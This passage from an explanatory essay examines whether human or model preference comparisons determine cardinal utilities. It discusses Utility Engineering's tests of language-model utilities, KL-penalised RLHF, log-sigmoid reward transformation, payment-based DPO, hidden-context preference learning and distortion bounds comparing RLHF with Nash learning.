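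Comparisons of clips can supply a unit of value that doesn't depend on raters' errors. If the traveller finds ten weekends in Paris exactly as good as five in Rome and five at home, and the weekends don't affect each other's value, then Paris is halfway in value between home and Rome. Marklund and Van Roy conclude that raters needn't compare lotteries, because a long enough clip can replace one, with the share of time spent in a state serving as its probability. This works because they assume that people rank lotteries by the expected sum of some reward. The traveller doesn't fit that assumption, because she might trade ten weekends in Paris for five in Rome and five at home, but she wants a 70% chance of Rome before she will trade a single weekend in Paris for a gamble between Rome and home.

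### Whether the scale predicts gambles

We can test whether a scale fitted to choices also predicts choices involving gambles by offering gambles among the options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering*, with language models making the choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They gave each pair to a model 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the share of replies for each outcome as the choice frequency.

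They then fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome its own average utility and spread. Separate spreads let the model fit Savage's example of the boy choosing between a pony and two bicycles, which Luce's rule gets wrong. For example, the ordinary bicycle could have a utility of 0, the pony 0.1 and the better bicycle 0.2, with a spread of 2 for the pony and 0.05 for each bicycle. The boy would then choose the pony over the ordinary bicycle 52% of the time, the better bicycle over the pony 52% of the time, and the better bicycle over the ordinary one 99.8% of the time. The model would fail if a second pony with a nicer saddle were added, because both ponies would have wide spreads and the boy would seem unsure which one he wanted.

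The fit needed 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible ones. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. These results support a stable ranking but provide no evidence about the gaps between utilities.

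The test with gambles does concern the gaps. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the options and fitted a utility to each lottery from the models' choices, as for any other outcome. They then compared this utility with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The fitting procedure does not force the two to agree. The traveller would fail this test, because her choice frequencies put Paris about a third of the way from home to Rome. A coin flip between Rome and home averages one half on that scale, so she should prefer the flip to Paris, but she does not.

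The error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the error and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers also tested uncertain events without stated odds. For example, they compared a model's utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average of its utilities for wins by individual candidates. For these events, the correlation was −0.68. They conclude that capable models increasingly behave like expected-utility maximizers.

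A correlation shows that the error shrinks, but the error may still be large. Noise could also explain part of the decline. Weaker models answer less consistently, so their utilities are noisier, and noise alone would make a lottery's utility differ from the average utility of its outcomes. Coin flips are a lenient test, because a model that placed every gamble halfway between its outcomes would pass all of them while ignoring the odds. In the election example, a model might give "a Democrat wins" a middling utility simply because the phrase resembles the descriptions of the individual wins. A more demanding test would transform the fitted utilities in ways that preserve their order and check whether the original spacing predicts the lotteries better than the transformed versions do.

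In a related test, Mazeika and colleagues came close to checking whether the utilities form a value function. They wrote 20 small decision processes, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. In one, a man who works hard for a promotion has a 70% chance of getting it, and a man who doesn't has a 20% chance. Either man burns out if he isn't promoted. If promotion has a utility of 1 and burning out −1, working hard should have a utility of 0.4 and not working hard −0.6. The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better, with a correlation of −0.56 between capability and error. The fit was much worse when the odds were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely.

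Choices about delay fitted a value function less well. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted an exponential curve poorly but closely followed a hyperbolic one, in which each further month of delay matters less than the one before. A fixed discount factor implies an exponential curve, so these utilities are hard to read as discounted returns of the usual kind.

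To test whether the answers depended on wording, the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and buried the questions in long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across all these versions. However, the researchers ran these checks themselves, on two related models, and a correlation can stay high when the spacing between utilities changes moderately.

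The order of the options had a larger effect. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome was listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. They average over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as split 50–50. Averaging improved the fit for a wide range of models.

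Averaging over both label orders preserves the ranking of outcomes but can distort the gaps between them. Suppose a model's habit of choosing "A" is worth 3 units on the logit scale, and the model prefers one outcome to another by 1 unit. It will choose the preferred outcome 98% of the time when that outcome is labeled A and 12% of the time when it is labeled B, which averages to 55%. Without the habit, it would choose that outcome 73% of the time. Converting 55% back into a gap gives 0.2 instead of 1. A true gap of 4 becomes 1.9 in the same way, so the ratio between the two gaps rises from 4 to about 9.

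The paper's most striking results depend only partly on the spacing between fitted utilities. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Finding the number of American lives that has the same utility as one Japanese life requires only an order, just as Hicks and Allen needed only an order to define the rate at which a person trades loaves for apples. But the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities for each country, then calculated the rates from the curves, so the result depends on the fitted gaps wherever a curve fills in quantities that the model never compared directly. The habit of answering "A" adds to the uncertainty, because with only 20 replies per pair, a wide range of quantities can look equally good.

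## Uses of a score for which its ranking is not enough

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores. If three answers to a question score 3, 2 and 0, the system returns the first, and it would still do so if the scores were squared to 9, 4 and 0. A developer can also use the scores to train the language model to write high-scoring answers more often, and squaring the scores then produces a different model.

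### Training with a penalty

Training on a reward model's scores usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this training. The penalty helps to preserve what the language model learned earlier and to keep it from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model happens to score highly. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model writes answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trained model writes it. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

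the average, over answers y drawn from π, of [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Here r(y) is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best π, we move the score inside the logarithm. Since r(y) = β × log exp(r(y)/β), the expression in brackets equals

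−β × log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)])

The products π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum Z turns them into probabilities, which we can call π*(y). The average is then β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero and π equals π*. The best trained model therefore follows the formula

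π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the reference model writes the three answers equally often and β is 1. With scores of 3, 2 and 0, the trained model writes them 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. With scores of 9, 4 and 0, it writes the first 99% of the time, the second 1% and the third almost never.

As with softmax, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the trained model. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so the developer can compensate for a different unit by adjusting β. But the same β applies to every prompt, so the unit has to be the same for every prompt. In the earlier spelling and drug-dose example, the fitted gaps were 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 1 for the dangerous dose, because raters noticed the mistake more often than the danger. If the reference model writes both answers to each question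 equally often and β is 1, the trained model makes the spelling mistake 1% of the time and recommends the dangerous dose 27% of the time. Best-of-n sampling would avoid both errors whenever the better answer was among the n.

### Choosing the spacing

Many sets of scores rank the answers in the same order, so a developer has to choose one for training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a choice from the goal that the trained model should write what the original model would write, given that the answer is good. They call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. By Bayes' rule, the trained model's probability of writing answer y should then be proportional to π_ref(y), the original model's probability of writing y, times the probability that y is good.

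With β at 1, the exponential formula gives this result if the exponential of the score equals the probability that y is good. The score should therefore be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is

u(y) = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r_ref))))

where r_ref is the reference answer's score. If the reference answer scores 2, our three answers have a 73%, 50% and 12% chance of being good, and the trained model writes them 54%, 37% and 9% of the time.

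This log-sigmoid transformation compresses the gaps between very good answers. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on the original scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between such answers, and that a fitted reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

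With the derivation, a developer chooses a reference answer instead of a spacing. A developer who wants outstanding answers will set a higher reference than one who wants acceptable answers, and the comparisons don't determine which reference is right. The transformation still depends on how often raters prefer an answer, so it can't show that the less noticeable error was the dangerous one.

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on a small PaLM 2 language model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference for harmlessness was the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th-percentile score among the original model's answers to the prompt. At the same KL divergence from the original model, training on transformed scores gave better answers according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM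 2 model. Models trained this way also relied less on two patterns that earn high scores, writing lists and telling users to consult a professional.

The larger reward model counted a helpful answer as a win only if it scored above the top 15% threshold, which is almost the goal built into the transformation. The PaLM 2 judge's results are better evidence, because that judge compared each answer with one from the original model.

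Neither part of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as the exponential formula predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse. The effect of a nonlinear transformation depends on where zero lies, which comparisons within a prompt do not determine.

The spacing between scores matters even for best-of-n sampling if the system adds two scores together. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Each answer's Bradley–Terry scores, measured relative to the references, add up to 4.4. If raters judge the two properties independently, the first answer has an 81% chance of beating the references on both and the second a 45% chance. The transformed scores are logarithms of the win probabilities, so adding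 them ranks the answers by their chance of winning on both. In tests with up to 191 answers per prompt, picking the answer with the highest transformed sum gave an answer above the original model's median on both properties more often than picking by a weighted sum of the original scores.

### Trading one prompt against another

Best-of-n sampling chooses an answer to each prompt separately. Training can't do this, because the same network writes all the answers, and a change that improves one answer can make another worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) trained a model on comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO), and tracked its loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

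A developer needs preferences between whole models to decide which improvements are worth their cost. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model if its only data are comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, and model 2 answers the second better. Two developers could agree about which answers are better, but one could care more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparison data would be identical, so any algorithm would choose the same model for both, and it would be wrong for one of them.

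In one example, a model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while another model improves the spelling and style of two other answers, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

The proof assumes that a developer's preferences fully determine each verdict. If raters instead made mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the frequency of their verdicts would reveal the gaps in utility between answers. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone will prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with an obvious mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two frequencies are then almost the same, although the second improvement matters far more.

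The order consistency that Sun and colleagues consider sufficient also covers answers to different prompts. That is more information than the impossibility proof allows, and sometimes it settles the trade-off. Suppose people rank the correct medical answer first, then the well-spelled answer, the misspelled one and the dangerous medical answer. The gap in value between the two medical answers then contains the whole gap between the two spelling answers, so correcting the medical answer is worth more. But if the first two answers swap places, the gaps only partly overlap, and even a perfect ranking of all four answers would not show which gap is larger.

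A ranking is therefore enough, as Sun and colleagues argue, for best-of-n sampling and any other method that can choose the best answer to each prompt independently. It is also enough for choosing between two models if one gives the better answer to every prompt. But as Whitfill and Slocum argue, training requires more than a ranking when improving some answers makes others worse, or when a limit on the KL divergence forces the developer to choose which answers to improve.

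### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured the gaps directly by asking five labellers the most they would be happy to pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. The labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than just picking the better answer. One pair had a value of 6.34 because the worse answer to a question about data structures was only the error message "#NAME?". Another had a value of 0.13 because both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was slightly more formal and informative.

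A version of DPO that uses these payments trains the language model to match the size of each gap as well as its direction. Solving the exponential formula for the score gives r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training brings the difference between the two answers' scores as close as possible to the stated payment.

On new pairs, the network trained on payments predicted payments with a mean squared error about 56% lower than the network trained on comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that payments contain information that comparisons lack. Part of the difference may arise simply because only the network trained on payments learned how large payments typically are. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution and count this against the Bradley–Terry model. This is weak evidence, because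 the model makes an assumption about raters' errors on a given pair, not about how the sizes of improvements vary across thousands of pairs.

The table compares the two kinds of training in their experiments with human data.

| Test | Comparisons | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the whole model that the labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree | 33.3% | 91.7% |
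| Ranks the better of two new answers higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results in the top two rows are the most relevant to the theorem. The two models in each test differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge each model as a whole. The methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases, and the payments usually led to the right choice. However, the same labeller both stated the payments and chose between the models, and may have tried to keep the answers consistent.

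The other rows come from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model, Mistral-7B. Training on payments barely changed how often the network ranked the better answer higher, but it improved results on the pairs that labellers considered important and worsened them on style. These results depend heavily on the set-up. With a smaller penalty weight, the payment-trained network ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and the comparison-trained network 50.0%, while with a larger weight both ranked only 34.0% correctly. In a simulation that took an existing reward model's scores as the truth, training on exact gaps gave a 50% higher average score than training on verdicts. The simulation shows how useful accurate gaps would be, but human labels are much less accurate.

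Whitfill and Slocum note that earlier researchers avoided numerical judgements because they expected noise and inconsistency. Agreement between labellers on a small shared set was only about 67%, and only one labeller judged each training pair, so errors on a pair could not average out. Large errors also do more damage in numerical judgements than in comparisons, because a careless extra zero can outweigh many accurate payments, while a careless verdict counts as only one wrong verdict.

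The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have. To make labellers comparable, it divides each labeller's figures by the standard deviation of those figures, which removes any real difference between labellers in how much they care overall. It's also unclear whose utility the payments measure. A labeller who reads a medical answer isn't going to take the drug, and a patient would probably pay far more for the right dose.

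### Combining people who disagree

Comparisons usually come from many people, and training combines their preferences into one set of scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B by 10 units. B's average utility is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units higher than A's. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted Bradley–Terry score is 0.41 higher than B's.

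This example assumes that units are comparable between people. A person's cardinal utility has an arbitrary unit, so multiplying the majority's utilities by 10 would represent each person's preferences equally well but give A the higher average. Anyone who wants to maximize average utility needs a reason to treat one person's unit as equal to another's.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits most users and greatly harms those who need the money. A user's income is an example of hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects a judgement but is not an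 input to the reward model. A rater's mood and the instructions the rater followed can also be hidden context.

If every pair of options is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against each of the others. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

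The Borda count can disagree with both the majority and average utility. In this example, everyone again picks what they prefer:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C, and A has by far the highest average utility. But B has the highest fitted score because it wins every comparison with C. If we removed C, which nobody likes best, A would have the highest score.

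Fitting the scores differently can't solve the problem in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't determine which option has the higher average utility. In the example with two answers, the data would be the same if the minority preferred B by only 1 unit, but A would then have the higher average. The fitted order is right in some cases, such as when people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same bell-curve distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that giving full weight to strong preferences can be dangerous, because it lets the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

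Their own method fits a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single number, so a wide distribution can indicate disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, requests designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. When they ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution, so the score near the bottom is low even if the average is high.

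### How much average utility comparisons can lose

How often people make mistakes can show how strongly they feel. If everyone in the 60–40 example chose according to the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking their preferred answer, the people who prefer A by 1 unit would pick it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 units would almost always pick B. A would then win only 44% of the comparisons, and the fitted score would correctly be higher for B.

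Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far such mistakes can be relied on. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. Users choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with differences in utility multiplied by k, which measures how consistently people choose. Using the same k for everyone also puts their utilities in a common unit, which assumes that people who choose equally consistently care equally. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 5 means a method can lose four-fifths of the achievable utility.

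If the probability of a choice rose linearly with the difference in utility, the share of votes would reveal average utility, and the distortion would be 1. But the curve flattens as the difference grows. With k at 10, a difference of 0.01 moves a user's probability of choosing an answer 2.5 percentage points above one half, while a difference of 1 moves it 50 points. The second difference is 100 times as large but has only 20 times the effect on the vote, so the weaker preference counts five times too much relative to the stronger one.

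This can make the best answer impossible to identify. Suppose 4.76% of users give one answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining users give that answer 0 and all the others 0.01. If k is 10, votes split evenly between the answers in every pair. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.0476, five times that of any other answer, but data with only one comparison per user can't distinguish it from the others. If there are many answers, a method will almost certainly pick a worse one.

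Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is 1.08 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5 and 5.0 when k is 10. The more consistently people choose, the less their choices show about how much they care. The table gives the distortion of the main training methods for large k, with unlimited comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model and then trains on its scores.

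| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about k, at most proportional to k² | grows at least exponentially with k |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. It does this without fitting a score to each answer. One of the permitted models has the highest average utility, U_best. Gölz and colleagues show that if a model with average utility U wins at least half of its comparisons with that model, then U/4 is at least U_best × s/k, where s is the amount by which the probability of choosing an answer exceeds one half when its utility is 1 higher than the other answer's. Rearranging this gives the formula above, so Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee.

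RLHF can do far worse when the comparisons involve answers that the trained model won't give. For example, all but one user in 5,000 might give answer X a utility of 0.1, Y a utility of 0 and Z a utility of 1, while the remaining user gives Y a utility of 1 and X and Z a utility of 0. Raters compare X and Y almost always with Z and hardly ever with each other. With k at 10, Y beats Z in 0.0245% of comparisons and X beats Z in 0.0223%, so Y gets a higher score than X. If the reference model almost never gives Z, the limit on KL divergence leaves only X and Y as options, and training favors Y even though the average utility of X is 500 times as high.

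This failure requires a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the reference model itself. According to Brodkey, Tamez and Roth's *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), Oko and colleagues answered this the same year for a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme scores before training. That version's distortion is at most proportional to k, which is much closer to the distortion of Nash learning.

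### Different answers for different groups

All of these methods train one model that gives everyone the same mix of answers. If a system could distinguish the two groups in the 60–40 example, it could give A to one and B to the other. Everyone would then get their preferred answer, and nobody would have to know whether the minority cared 1 unit or 10.

Brodkey and colleagues extend the distortion guarantee to systems that know which groups a user belongs to, for instance from account settings. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately in each. Overlapping groups are harder, because 20 groups can produce more than a million membership combinations, most with too few users to learn from. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm keeps a mix of answers for each group and serves each user a weighted average of the mixes for that user's groups. After each comparison, it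 updates the mixes for all of that user's groups.

With enough comparisons, every group gets the same guarantee on distortion that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. A group's distortion compares its average utility with what it would get from the single mix of answers that is best for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the limit on KL divergence allows the system to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, however consistently people choose.

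A test of the algorithm used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and other people's ratings to measure utility. It grouped people by characteristics such as age, gender and expertise in coffee. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group did better with random coffees than with Nash learning, which learns one mix for everyone.

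In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The new algorithm had a worst-group distortion of 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning. Answers chosen at random did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

In both tests, the simulated comparisons followed the ratings exactly, apart from ties. This corresponds to an infinite k, for which the theory gives no guarantee, yet the losses were small. With k at 4, the results were similar (1.09 against 1.27 for the coffees). Worst-case distortion is evidently a poor guide to the loss on ordinary data, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's possible answers. The measured losses also depend on treating ratings as cardinal utilities, with each step on the rating scale worth the same amount to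 every person.
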